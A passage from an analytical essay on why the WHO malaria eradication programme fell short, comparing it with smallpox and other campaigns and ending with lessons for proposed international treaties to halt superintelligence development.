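The programme is usually credited with eliminating malaria in 37 countries. That figure appears in *Eliminating Malaria* (2011), a history that WHO staff wrote for the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, a coalition of governments, donors and health agencies. Of the 143 countries that had malaria in 1950, 37 were free of it by 1978, 27 of them in Europe and the Americas. But 1978 is nine years after the World Health Assembly dropped its deadline, and counts that stop earlier are lower.

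| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 16 countries and territories | WHO certified them malaria-free between 1955 and 1972 |
| 20 countries | WHO certified them between 1960 and the mid-1970s |
| 28 entries on a list | They ended malaria between 1955 and 1972, with or without a certificate |
| 37 countries | They had malaria in 1950 and were free of it by 1978 |

Certification lags behind the end of malaria because WHO certifies a country only when it asks and has gone three years without transmission, a requirement that UN Geneva (2025) describes as still in force. Jordan, Lebanon and Qatar ended malaria in this period without being certified. The list of 28 also depends on borders, since it treats Yugoslavia as one entry and most of the Soviet Union as another, and includes only the north of Venezuela. Probably around two dozen countries and territories, several of them very small, had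 ended malaria by 1969.

The foreword to the Partnership's history also credits the programme with clearing malaria from Europe and Australia. But the history's later chapters list Australia and Greece among the places that became malaria-free between the mid-1970s and the late 1990s.

The number of people freed from malaria is even less certain. The history's figure for 1969, 1.4 billion or almost 40% of the world's population, counts the people covered by the programme's activities. That presumably includes hundreds of millions in India, where malaria was already coming back.

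### How much of this was the programme's doing?

Malaria had been declining for a century before 1955. Britain, Germany and Sweden are on WHO's separate list of places where it had never existed or had disappeared without specific measures. Other countries in north-western Europe had practically eliminated malaria by the Second World War with local mosquito control, microscopes and quinine. The United States, Italy and the Netherlands are among the 28, although a campaign that began in 1955 can have contributed little to eliminating malaria there.

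Economic change also helped to reduce malaria. In *A sticky situation*, Smith and colleagues cite a proposal that farm machinery helped to end malaria in the United States, because it ended sharecropping and people moved away from the most malarious countryside. In parts of Europe, malaria died out where the local mosquitoes fed on cattle instead of people.

Elimination in the tropical places on the list is easier to credit to the programme. Twelve of the 28 entries lie in the tropics or on their edge, among them Mauritius, Jamaica, Cuba and Taiwan. Eleven of the twelve are islands or parts of islands, where fewer infected people arrive from outside. The other is northern Venezuela, where Gabaldón had declined to follow the standard plan. So no tropical mainland territory on the list eliminated malaria by following WHO's advice.

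Nájera, whom the Roll Back Malaria Partnership quotes, observed that malaria rarely returned to countries whose control programmes had begun before 1955, but often returned after the apparent success of new vertical programmes. This suggests that the older malaria services deserve much of the credit. The explanation could also be the early start itself, which gave those countries more years of work before the money ran out.

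But the list of eliminations leaves out much of the benefit, because even a temporary fall in malaria as large as India's saved a great many lives.

### Where malaria went, it mostly stayed away

To find out how long the gains had lasted, Smith and colleagues took a list of 131 attempts to eliminate malaria, which other researchers had classified as 50 successes, 49 failures and 32 still under way. They checked the successes and failures against the review by Cohen and colleagues, which had found 75 resurgences in 61 countries.

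| Outcome of the attempt | Countries | Later resurgence |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Succeeded | 50 | 4 (8%) |

Macdonald's theory predicts the result in the first row. The mosquitoes were still there, so malaria spread again when programmes weakened, which was the usual cause of resurgence in Cohen and colleagues' review. The second row is surprising because most of the 50 successful countries had also stopped spraying, still had mosquitoes capable of carrying malaria, and kept receiving infected travellers. Two of the four that lost their malaria-free status have since regained it.

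Infected travellers caused few local cases in countries that had eliminated malaria. In 30 such countries, researchers found 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 caught locally. These counts allow a rough estimate of the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. One imported case leads to R local cases, then R² more, and so on, for a total of R/(1 − R). R therefore equals the local share of all cases, which here is about 0.02.

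Smith and colleagues report an average of about 0.04 across separate estimates for each country and year. About 85% of the estimates are below 0.01, but a few large outbreaks in Armenia, Greece, Mauritius and Turkmenistan raise the average. The number must have been above one when malaria was endemic, so 0.04 implies a fall of at least 25-fold. Smith and colleagues put the fall at 50-fold or more, which would follow if the number had started at two or higher.

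The true figure may be even lower, because health services probably record fewer than half of imported cases and investigate more thoroughly once they suspect local spread.

The comparison between successes and failures omits the 32 attempts still under way, so it is less secure than it looks. The Roll Back Malaria Partnership reports that ten countries were running national elimination programmes in 2010, and that most of them had already stopped transmission once, in the 1950s or 1960s. A country where malaria had returned and that was trying again could easily be among those omitted. But six more such cases among the successes would raise the resurgence rate only from 8% to about 18%, still far below 73%.

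Ceylon's classification depends on a handful of infections. The country was down to six local cases before its epidemic, but it had not eliminated malaria, so it counts as a failure that resurged. If health workers had cleared those last infections, Ceylon might have become a lasting success. Or a traveller might have brought malaria back and started the epidemic anyway. Ceylon would then count as a resurgence after elimination, and the gap between the two groups would be slightly smaller.

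### Were the successful countries different from the start?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the programme succeeded in countries where success was easy to sustain. These countries had an average income of $7,598 per person, compared with $2,069 in the countries that failed, and about three times as many doctors per person. In 1900, long before DDT, about 20% of their people carried malaria parasites, compared with 33% in the others. On this view, most of the differences between the two groups existed before the programme began.

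Smith and colleagues think this is only part of the answer. Countries with resurgences were poorer and had fewer doctors, but once the analysis accounted for whether a country had achieved elimination, none of income, number of doctors or early parasite rates reliably predicted resurgence. South Korea was the poorest country where malaria returned after elimination, and fourteen poorer countries kept it out.

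The fourteen countries are better evidence than the statistical test. With only four resurgences among the successes, the test had little chance of detecting an effect of income, and the result for income still came close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077). Income also affects whether a country eliminates malaria, so controlling for elimination removes some of the effect the test was meant to detect.

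### Did elimination change them?

The alternative is that eliminating malaria from a country makes it harder for the disease to return. Smith and colleagues base their version on immunity. Where malaria is common, many immune adults never seek treatment, so they go on infecting mosquitoes for months. Some years after elimination, almost everyone who catches malaria falls ill, and a patient who gets prompt treatment passes on very little.

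Suppose that treated people infect nobody, and that half of all infections are treated while many people are immune, rising to nine-tenths once immunity has faded.

| New cases from each untreated case | New cases on average, half treated | New cases on average, nine-tenths treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 |

Treatment alone ends malaria in the first row but not in the last. In the middle row, malaria persists if it is already present but cannot re-establish itself after elimination. Smith and colleagues call elimination "sticky" in such places. With these invented figures, elimination is sticky wherever an untreated case causes between two and ten others.

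To reach the sticky state, a country has to keep controlling mosquitoes until immunity fades, even if the parasite seems to have gone sooner. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, whether malaria came back could depend on whether mosquito control lasted five years or eight. The programme had planned for only about four. If the theory is right, the push to finish before resistance spread gave countries a reason to stop too early.

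But the theory fits Ceylon badly. Teams there had sprayed for most of the eighteen years up to 1963, which should have been long enough for immunity to fade. Patients could also get treatment fairly easily, yet malaria returned. Transmission there may have been too intense for treatment alone to contain. Smith and colleagues also give a large role to outbreak control, which Ceylon neglected. Because the parasite develops slowly in both people and mosquitoes, a health service has roughly a month to react to an imported case.

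Travel may explain part of the stability, even if immunity has not changed. Imported cases mostly turn up in cities, where mosquitoes transmit malaria poorly. Smith and colleagues compared maps of transmission and travel time and found that in over half of malarious countries, the reproduction number was over a hundred times as high in areas more than four hours from a large town as in the towns. A figure of 0.04 may therefore describe the places where travellers go, while remote districts in the same country remain capable of an explosive epidemic. A country therefore has good reason to clear those districts completely, because few infected visitors will reach them afterwards.

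Mosquitoes sometimes became resistant to insecticides. DDT removed *Anopheles funestus* from much of its range in South Africa, and the species stayed rare for a time after the country switched to pyrethroids. It eventually returned, resistant to pyrethroids, and malaria returned too.

Elimination may also make countries richer, which would help them keep malaria out, but the direct evidence for this is weak. Smith and colleagues conclude that the causes differ by country, and they do not claim that elimination would last where transmission is most intense. Climate, wealth and good clinics probably explain more of the stability than any permanent effect of the campaign, although the fourteen poorer countries show that wealth was not essential.

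### Failure or partial success?

Soper said that an attempt to eradicate a species ended in "glorious success or dismal failure", and by that standard his own campaign failed. Critics such as Litsios and Malagón, and Cueto as Arguin reads him, also judge it a failure, but they do so because they fault the plan itself.

Smith and colleagues reject Soper's standard and call the programme a partial success. Soper's standard suits smallpox, because every country had to keep vaccinating until the disease was gone everywhere. A country that eliminates malaria can often stop spraying while its neighbours are still infected, and it sends them fewer infected travellers. The foreword to *Eliminating Malaria* takes a similar view, and weighs the success in the 37 countries against the programme's failure to reach its goal.

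The programme's results are better described as a partial success than as a failure. Of the 50 countries that eliminated malaria, 46 have had no recorded resurgence, some of them for half a century, and the persistence of malaria in Nigeria does not make that a failure. The critics have a stronger case about the countries that got only part of the way. Nearly three-quarters of the failed attempts ended in resurgence, often after people had lost some of their immunity. Joining was a good decision for governments that could realistically eliminate malaria, but the others would have done better with a control service they could afford to keep.

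### The goal returns

Seventeen more countries eliminated malaria in the four decades after the programme ended. WHO stopped certifying elimination in 1987 and did not start again for twenty years. By then health services had three important new tools: nets treated with insecticide, drug combinations based on artemisinin, and rapid tests that a village health worker can use without a microscope.

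In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates, whose foundation had become a major funder of malaria work, revived the call for eradication. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, endorsed it immediately. The following year the Roll Back Malaria Partnership adopted eradication as its long-term goal and aimed to eliminate malaria in at least eight to ten more countries by 2015.

WHO also asked a strategic advisory group whether eradication was feasible. In its full report, published in 2020, the group supported the goal but advised against setting a date, because the existing tools would not be enough. This is close to what the Assembly decided in 1969, except that each country can now work towards elimination on its own schedule, without a global deadline.

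Certifications have since become fairly frequent. Cabo Verde and Egypt received theirs in 2024, and Georgia, Suriname and Timor-Leste in 2025, which brought the total to 47 countries and one territory, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). Egypt's certification came roughly seventy years after the DDT demonstrations in the oases. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that the number of countries with endemic malaria fell from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024, while the number with fewer than ten locally caught cases rose from four to 24.

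Xinhua's *Sri Lanka marks decade as malaria-free country* (2026) reports that Sri Lanka, formerly Ceylon, has prevented local transmission since it was certified malaria-free in 2016. Bhutan may be certified next. Herriman's *Bhutan* (2026) reports that the country has recorded no local cases since 2022 and that a WHO mission inspected its surveillance in August 2026.

### Malaria in 2025 and 2026

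Fewer countries now have malaria, but progress in reducing total cases and deaths has stalled. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates 610,000 deaths and 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more cases than in 2023.

| | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 people at risk | 59 | 64 |
| Deaths | 578,000 | 610,000 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people at risk | 14.9 | 13.8 |

WHO's strategy had called for cuts of at least 75% in malaria case and death rates by 2025. Global cases can rise even as more countries eliminate malaria, because most countries that eliminate it had little left. The African region, most of which the eradication programme left out, accounts for about 94% of cases and 95% of deaths, and three-quarters of malaria deaths there are among children under five. Annual cases in Ethiopia and Madagascar rose by nearly five million in total between 2023 and 2024.

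The same report estimates that malaria work has prevented 14 million deaths since 2000, a million of them in 2024, though better living standards and the growth of cities also helped. Twenty-four countries now give children a malaria vaccine. Yet fewer than half of the people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa sleep under a treated net, a share that has hardly changed since 2015.

Resistance threatens both the nets and the drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, 48 of the 53 countries that tested mosquitoes confirmed resistance to pyrethroids, the insecticides on ordinary nets. Manufacturers have responded with nets that add a second active ingredient or a chemical that counters resistance. These nets made up 10% of shipments to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and 84% in 2024. *Anopheles stephensi*, the city mosquito that became resistant to one insecticide after another in Iran, has reached nine African countries.

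Partial resistance to artemisinin, which makes the drug clear parasites more slowly, is now confirmed in four African countries and suspected in four more. In parts of Uganda, over half of the parasites carry mutations linked to resistance. Cases can still fall despite resistance. Around the Mekong, where artemisinin resistance first appeared, locally caught *falciparum* cases fell by 89% between 2015 and 2024.

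Funding is the more immediate problem. Malaria work received $3.9 billion in 2024, 42% of the target for 2025. Foreign sources supplied 56% of it, whereas Colombia and Mexico had paid about three-quarters of the cost of their own eradication campaigns, so today's programmes are more exposed when donors leave. International aid fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, and the cuts forced countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys, so some may be slow to notice a resurgence. The Global Fund, which finances much of the work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, describes the reductions as abrupt and far-reaching in its *Results Report 2026* (2026).

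National figures since then are mixed. They count the cases and deaths that health services record, so they are not comparable with WHO's estimates. Burkina Faso, where spraying had made so little difference in the 1950s, reported 32% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and deaths fell from around 3,500 to just under 2,000, but it still had about 7.3 million cases (allAfrica, *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*, 2026). The Democratic Republic of Congo recorded more than 26 million infections and 29,938 deaths in 2025 (Boechat, *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025*, 2026).

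Cases have risen across southern Africa over the past two years, as allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reports. Namibia, which had once hoped to eliminate malaria by 2015, confirmed 122,612 cases and 122 deaths between January and early September 2026. Four-fifths of the infections were caught within the country. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that the previous spraying campaign reached only about 40% of the households it was meant to cover, against a recommended 85%. If transmission were spread evenly across those households, spraying 40% of them could not have halved it, however well the insecticide worked.

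## How does counting failures change what eradication campaigns teach?

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, so people planning other worldwide efforts, including some campaigners on AI, tend to look to it for lessons. Malaria is a useful comparison because WHO worked on both diseases in the same years, with many of the same governments, and only the smallpox campaign succeeded.

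### What goes wrong when people study only successes

Researchers call this problem selection bias. Geddes (1990) explained it with imaginary countries in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Suppose countries A and B have grown quickly, and both have some feature X. A researcher who looks only at A and B may conclude that X made them grow. But if the slow-growing countries also have X, then X cannot be what sets A and B apart.

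Her real example was about labour repression. Scholars studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had noticed that all five governments kept workers under tight control during their years of fastest growth, and several concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression, from 1 where unions were free to 4 where they were illegal or wholly under government control, and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth, but across the developing world it accounted for only 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

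Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since an analysis that allowed for other causes might still find an effect. But evidence from only five fast-growing countries could not have established it. The East Asian sample was also misleading, even though it was defined by geography, because the whole region was growing unusually fast. Supporters of malaria eradication made a similar mistake in 1955, when they generalised from places where DDT had already worked.

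*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) argues that selection bias matters even to researchers who do not want to generalise. Someone who only wants to know why smallpox disappeared will still be tempted to credit whatever the eradication campaign happened to do.

Studying only failures is no better than studying only successes. In 1965 the microbiologist René Dubos predicted that eradication programmes would end up as "a curiosity item on library shelves", but the last natural case of smallpox occurred twelve years later. In *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS*, Bhatia, Enoch and colleagues (2019) drew lessons from malaria, leprosy and tuberculosis, partly because efforts to control them had succeeded to varying degrees. These three diseases are a better sample than smallpox alone, but none has been eradicated, so they cannot show what eradication requires.

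### Smallpox and malaria compared

*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what malaria campaigns can learn from smallpox, lists superpower backing and a strong, well-connected leader among the reasons smallpox eradication succeeded, but the malaria programme also had both.

| Feature | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by the World Health Assembly | Yes, in 1959 | Yes, in 1955 |
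| Great-power support | American money, Soviet vaccine | American money |
| Determined leaders | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine with lasting protection | Yes | No |
| Cases that are easy to see | Yes, from the rash | No, many carriers feel well |
| Spreads without mosquitoes | Yes | No |
| Methods that countries could adapt | Yes | No, one standard plan |

The first three features cannot explain why smallpox disappeared and malaria did not. They may still be necessary, since a campaign without money or leaders would probably fail, but they are not enough. Any of the other four could explain the difference, alone or in combination, and two cases are too few to show which ones do.

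Money is the clearest example, because malaria eradication had far more of it than smallpox eradication. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) give the figures in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history. Between 1959 and 1966, malaria eradication received $107.9 million, or 27% of all the funds WHO handled, while smallpox eradication received $2.4 million, or 0.6%. Even from 1967 to 1970, after the smallpox campaign had expanded, malaria received about four times as much.

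The Assembly's vote to eradicate smallpox did little by itself. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it in 1958, and delegates approved it unanimously the following year. WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone in the affected areas would cost $97.7 million, but the delegates didn't ask where the money would come from. At the start of 1966, the smallpox staff at headquarters was one doctor and a secretary.

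Determined leadership could even do harm. Wilbur Downs of the Rockefeller Foundation recalled raising doubts about DDT at a meeting in Mexico's health ministry in the early 1950s, based on the habits of the local mosquitoes and the way mud walls broke down the insecticide. Downs wrote that Soper "put both hands around my neck and shook me vigorously" and complained that such talk was holding up eradication around the world. The foundation closed Downs's project soon afterwards.

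### Seven campaigns

Adding the other global campaigns against human diseases gives a longer record.

| Disease | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | 1909 | Failed |
| Yellow fever | 1918 | Failed |
| Yaws | Mid-1950s | Failed, though eradication is again a goal |
| Malaria | 1955 | Failed |
| Smallpox | 1959, expanded in 1967 | Succeeded; last natural case in 1977 |
| Guinea worm | 1986 | Unfinished; 10 human cases in 2025 |
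| Polio | 1988 | Unfinished; 48 wild cases in 2026 by 24 October |

The Rockefeller philanthropies ran the first two. The hookworm campaign began in the American South, where staff examined more than two million people in five years, and spread to 52 countries. Nobody checked whether it was removing the parasite until years later, when field studies found that people had fewer worms and were less ill, but that nearly as many were infected as before.

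The yellow fever campaign seemed to come closer to success. Its organisers believed that the virus infected only people and could not persist in towns of fewer than 50,000, so they attacked mosquitoes in the larger cities. From April 1927 to March 1928 nobody reported a case anywhere in the Americas. Then the disease reappeared in north-east Brazil and spread to Rio de Janeiro. Few rural clinics had been reporting cases, and officials had taken the lack of reports as a good sign. In 1932 researchers established that wild animals also carried the virus, which meant that yellow fever could not be eradicated.

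Yaws, a disfiguring bacterial disease of the rural tropics, looked like an easier target because one injection of penicillin cured it. But some infected people had no symptoms and others relapsed after the teams had left. By 1967 health officials had stopped talking about eradicating it.

The polio campaign has been close to success for years. Polio paralysed about 350,000 children a year in 1988, when the campaign set out to eradicate it by 2000 (González-Silva and Rabinovich, 2021, *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*). The count for 2025 was 52 cases of wild polio, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan, the last two countries where the wild virus is endemic (Herriman, 2026, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*).

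In 2026 polio cases have risen in Afghanistan and fallen in Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) puts Afghanistan's total at 42 by 23 October, already twice the previous year's. Pakistan had six by early October, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026). The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 48, which excludes outbreaks that start from the oral vaccine. That vaccine contains a weakened live virus that occasionally regains the ability to paralyse. Such outbreaks caused 318 cases in 2019.

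Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, is even closer to eradication by number of cases. But it has turned up in animals, as yellow fever did, and the campaign may take many more years.

The success rate of eradication campaigns depends on which ones are counted. Of the five finished campaigns, one succeeded, or 20%. The rate is 50% if we count only the two that had a formal commitment from the World Health Assembly to global eradication. Adding rinderpest, a cattle disease that veterinarians had eradicated by 2011, to the original five makes it two in six. If the polio and Guinea worm campaigns both succeed, the rate for human diseases will be three in seven, and if both fail it will be one in seven.

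Even if everyone agreed on the list of campaigns, it would be too short to give a reliable success rate. With one success in five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. That calculation also wrongly assumes that the campaigns were alike and that none affected another. A worm, a virus in monkeys and a parasite in mosquitoes are very different targets. A campaign can also do a great deal of good without eradicating the disease, as the malaria campaign did.

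### How one campaign affected the next

The early failures were not independent of one another, because some of the same people worked on several of the campaigns. Wickliffe Rose directed the hookworm work and then helped to start the yellow fever campaign. Soper joined the hookworm campaign in Brazil in 1920, took over the country's yellow fever service and later applied its methods to malaria. If those methods had a weakness, all three campaigns would have shared it.

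The smallpox campaign's leaders say they learned from malaria. D. A. Henderson and Isao Arita, who wrote the expanded plan with colleagues in 1965 and later ran the campaign, also co-wrote WHO's official history of it. That history, by Fenner and colleagues, describes three deliberate changes. WHO gave countries principles to adapt instead of a detailed standard plan. Countries were to report cases from the start, whereas malaria programmes had usually added surveillance late in the attack phase. WHO would also encourage research throughout.

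Senior WHO staff resisted including research in the plan. As with malaria, they thought they already knew enough and lacked only money and administration. To include research at all, the planners had to add a sentence expressing the hope that national funds would pay for it.

Nájera and colleagues add that each national smallpox programme was meant to fit into the country's health services, and that staff investigated outbreaks and clusters before trying to trace every case. Starting with clusters would have suited Ceylon in 1965, when small clusters of malaria were growing and nobody responded.

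But the failure of malaria eradication does not fully explain these changes. WHO's first smallpox plan, in January 1959, already called for a service integrated with general public health, when the malaria programme was still expanding. The emphasis on case reporting came from Alexander Langmuir, an American epidemiologist under whom Henderson had worked for a decade. Henderson and Arita might have designed much the same campaign if malaria eradication had been going well.

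The official history also calls for caution. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, criticise it for using WHO's archives selectively and for concentrating on the years after 1967, when its authors were in charge. They point to pilot projects in India and East Pakistan in the early 1960s and vaccination campaigns in South America, which gave governments evidence that a larger effort could work. On this view, the smallpox campaign learned at least as much from its own early years as from malaria.

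The malaria programme's failure also made smallpox harder to eradicate. UNICEF, which had spent heavily on malaria, refused to join another mass eradication campaign. Malaria teams were already visiting every house and could have looked for smallpox or given vaccinations, but in most countries their managers refused to take on other work. In Ethiopia, they blocked the smallpox programme until 1971.

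### Candau and the vote of 1966

Candau, still WHO's director-general, had lost confidence in eradication by 1966, but participants disagree about whether he opposed the smallpox campaign. Henderson portrays him as working against it behind the scenes, while Arita recalls him defending it before WHO's Executive Board that January. Bhattacharya and Campani add that he flew to Washington to secure American support.

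These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the Assembly had instructed Candau to produce a plan, and he could do so in public while doubting in private that it would work. He told WHO's regional directors about his doubts soon after the Assembly approved the money. That July, senior staff cut the headquarters budget for smallpox, reducing consultants' time from 23 months to three. They restored the money after Henderson threatened not to take the job.

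The vote that funded the smallpox campaign was on WHO's entire budget for 1967, $51.5 million, of which $2.4 million was for smallpox. The budget passed by 60 votes to 26, two more than the 58 it needed for a two-thirds majority. Many accounts report instead that the campaign itself passed by two votes.

Three supporters could have defeated the budget by voting against it. Abstaining would have had less effect, because the two-thirds rule counted only votes cast. If eight supporters had abstained, the budget would still have passed by 52 votes to 26.

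Defeat would not necessarily have ended the campaign either. Just before this vote, the Assembly had rejected two smaller budgets, from France and the United States, that set aside about $1 million and $1.4 million for smallpox. The dispute was mainly about how fast WHO's spending should grow. If the larger budget had also failed, the members would probably have compromised and the campaign would have started more slowly. That could still have mattered a good deal to a campaign with so little money.

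### How much of the difference was biological?

If malaria was impossible to eradicate with the tools of the 1950s, the programme's failure teaches little about how to organise a global campaign. Smallpox was easier to eradicate. It passed directly between people in close contact, no animal carried it, and a freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat. Anyone could recognise a typical case without a microscope.

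Comparing the malaria and smallpox campaigns in places where they overlapped helps separate biology from other causes of failure. In July 1966, WHO's regional director for South-East Asia wrote that smallpox eradication was unlikely there in the near future because health services were weak and money was short. The same conditions were then helping malaria return in India, yet smallpox disappeared from the region within about ten years. Weak health services alone therefore cannot explain why malaria survived. Henderson (1987), in *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme*, was encouraged by how well national health services had run their own campaigns.

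This is probably because eradicating malaria required more of those services. A village health worker could report a smallpox rash, but finding the last malaria carriers meant testing the blood of people who felt well. Smallpox also disappeared from northern Nigeria, where even the well-funded Garki Project could not stop malaria.

The Garki project is the best evidence that biology determined the outcome in the African savanna. No reform of WHO's management would have ended transmission there with the available tools. The failure is therefore an argument against promising a worldwide result before anyone knew how to achieve it in the hardest places, but not an argument against central direction or for local freedom.

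In Ceylon and India, however, spraying had come close to ending malaria, so biology did not rule out eradication there. Other campaigns can therefore learn from the operational failures that let the disease return.

Smallpox offers another test of organisation, because the virus stayed the same while the campaign changed. The disease was endemic in 59 countries and territories in 1959, in 31 at the beginning of 1967, when the expanded campaign began, and in none by the end of 1977. The number fell by about three or four a year before the expanded campaign and by about three a year during it. The later countries were mostly harder to clear of smallpox, so the expanded campaign may still have made a large difference. But it had more money as well as new methods, so it is hard to say how much the flexible approach contributed.

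One new method clearly mattered against smallpox. The disease persisted among unvaccinated people even where overall vaccination rates were high, so campaigns shifted from vaccinating whole populations to finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them. This worked because the sick were visible and a single vaccination protected their neighbours. A malaria programme that copied this method would have missed every carrier without symptoms, and it had no vaccine to give.

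The polio campaign shows how much it matters whether health workers can see who has been infected and who has been vaccinated. Like smallpox, polio has an effective vaccine and isn't spread by mosquitoes, and its organisers could learn from the smallpox campaign. But only about one infected person in 200 is paralysed, so the 48 cases found in 2026 imply roughly 10,000 infections. Laboratories have to confirm each case because other illnesses cause similar paralysis. Vaccination leaves no mark, so teams have to vaccinate every child again in each round. The first budget was $155 million for 1989 to 2000, while the budget for 2019 to 2023 alone was $4.2 billion.

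Politics has also held back polio eradication, because insurgents in the remaining areas have banned house-to-house vaccination. Henderson foresaw some of the difficulty. In 1981, a year after WHO celebrated the end of smallpox, he concluded that no other disease was a suitable candidate for global eradication in the near future. He later became one of the polio campaign's most influential early critics.

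## What does the failure mean for plans to stop dangerous AI?

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They fear that nobody could control such a system and that it might kill everyone. The malaria programme is relevant to their remedy, which depends on worldwide cooperation lasting many years, but not to whether they are right about the danger. Hardly anyone writing about AI has discussed the programme, so the comparison is based on reasoning rather than published findings.

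### The precedents that advocates cite

The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020) went to Viktor Zhdanov, who proposed eradicating smallpox, and William Foege, the American doctor who developed the strategy of vaccinating people around outbreaks. The institute is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, though its award announcement did not mention AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, called biology "a role model for other sciences" because biologists had helped to end smallpox and ban biological weapons.

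Rosenberg and Foege (2023), in *Let's be good ancestors and learn these public health lessons*, drew nine lessons from smallpox that they hoped would help against future threats, including AI that "gets out of hand". The malaria programme also had some of what they list, including strong leadership, coalitions and political will, but it did much worse at avoiding certainty, evaluating results and respecting local culture. Biology aside, these three weaknesses are better candidates for explaining why smallpox was eradicated and malaria was not.

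Smallpox vaccination could stop once the virus had gone, but halting AI would leave the chips, the researchers and the published methods in place. Somebody would have to keep monitoring them for as long as superintelligence remained dangerous to build. That is closer to controlling a disease than to eradicating it, and it resembles the malaria programme's maintenance phase.

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 draw on arms control instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs, put sizeable clusters of AI chips under inspection and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. The paper cites precedents throughout, including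 the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap existing ships, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections at short notice.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) compares a ban with nuclear non-proliferation and points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and a nuclear treaty of the 1980s.

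Scher and his colleagues caution that a precedent shows that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave before the draft came out, Scher (2025) also cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that banned ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs. But he warned that earlier treaties had flaws and that AI would not be easy to govern. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. More capable AI is also more useful and more dangerous, and people do not yet agree that it is dangerous.

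Much more money is also at stake in AI than was in CFCs. Scher put the CFC market at around $10 billion when the Montreal Protocol was agreed, and the value of Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but the AI industry is clearly far larger. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten its builder too, which works in a treaty's favour.

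### Failures, restraint and the record of treaties

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found the comparison useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Researchers also learn from failures, especially the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

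Governments voted overwhelmingly for the malaria programme, paid for it and carried it out for years before it failed, whereas the Baruch Plan failed before anyone had adopted it. People planning an AI treaty need to study both kinds of failure, because a treaty can still fail after governments sign it.

Famous failures can also make history look too discouraging. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the dangerous technologies that states built and overlook the ones they abandoned. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Many other decisions to abandon a technology probably left no public record. This selection bias is the opposite of the one that comes from studying only successful campaigns, and a fair count would have to correct for both.

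Maas notes that the technologies states gave up often had uncertain benefits and no profitable uses during development, which is much less true of AI. He does not conclude that restraint on AI would be easy. A halt also requires every capable country to refrain at the same time. If each of ten countries had a 95% chance of refraining, independently of the others, the chance that all ten refrained would be about 60%.

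Treaties are meant to improve those odds, but their record is poor. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a meta-analysis they published with colleagues in 2022. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, but treaties on security, the environment, human rights and other subjects had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier added that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better.

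These averages are a weak guide to any single treaty. The researchers had enough detail to combine only 82 studies, and failing to detect an effect does not show there was none. They also left out treaties between just two countries, including the main American–Soviet arms agreements that MIRI uses as models.

MIRI's draft has some of the features that did well, since it starts with two governments, the United States and China, and provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force. But its enforcement is weakest against those two, which would initially form the Executive Council. The council could approve an inspection of a suspected secret site only by consensus, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft therefore calls for both to keep using their intelligence services to check on each other.

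### Does a closing window justify haste?

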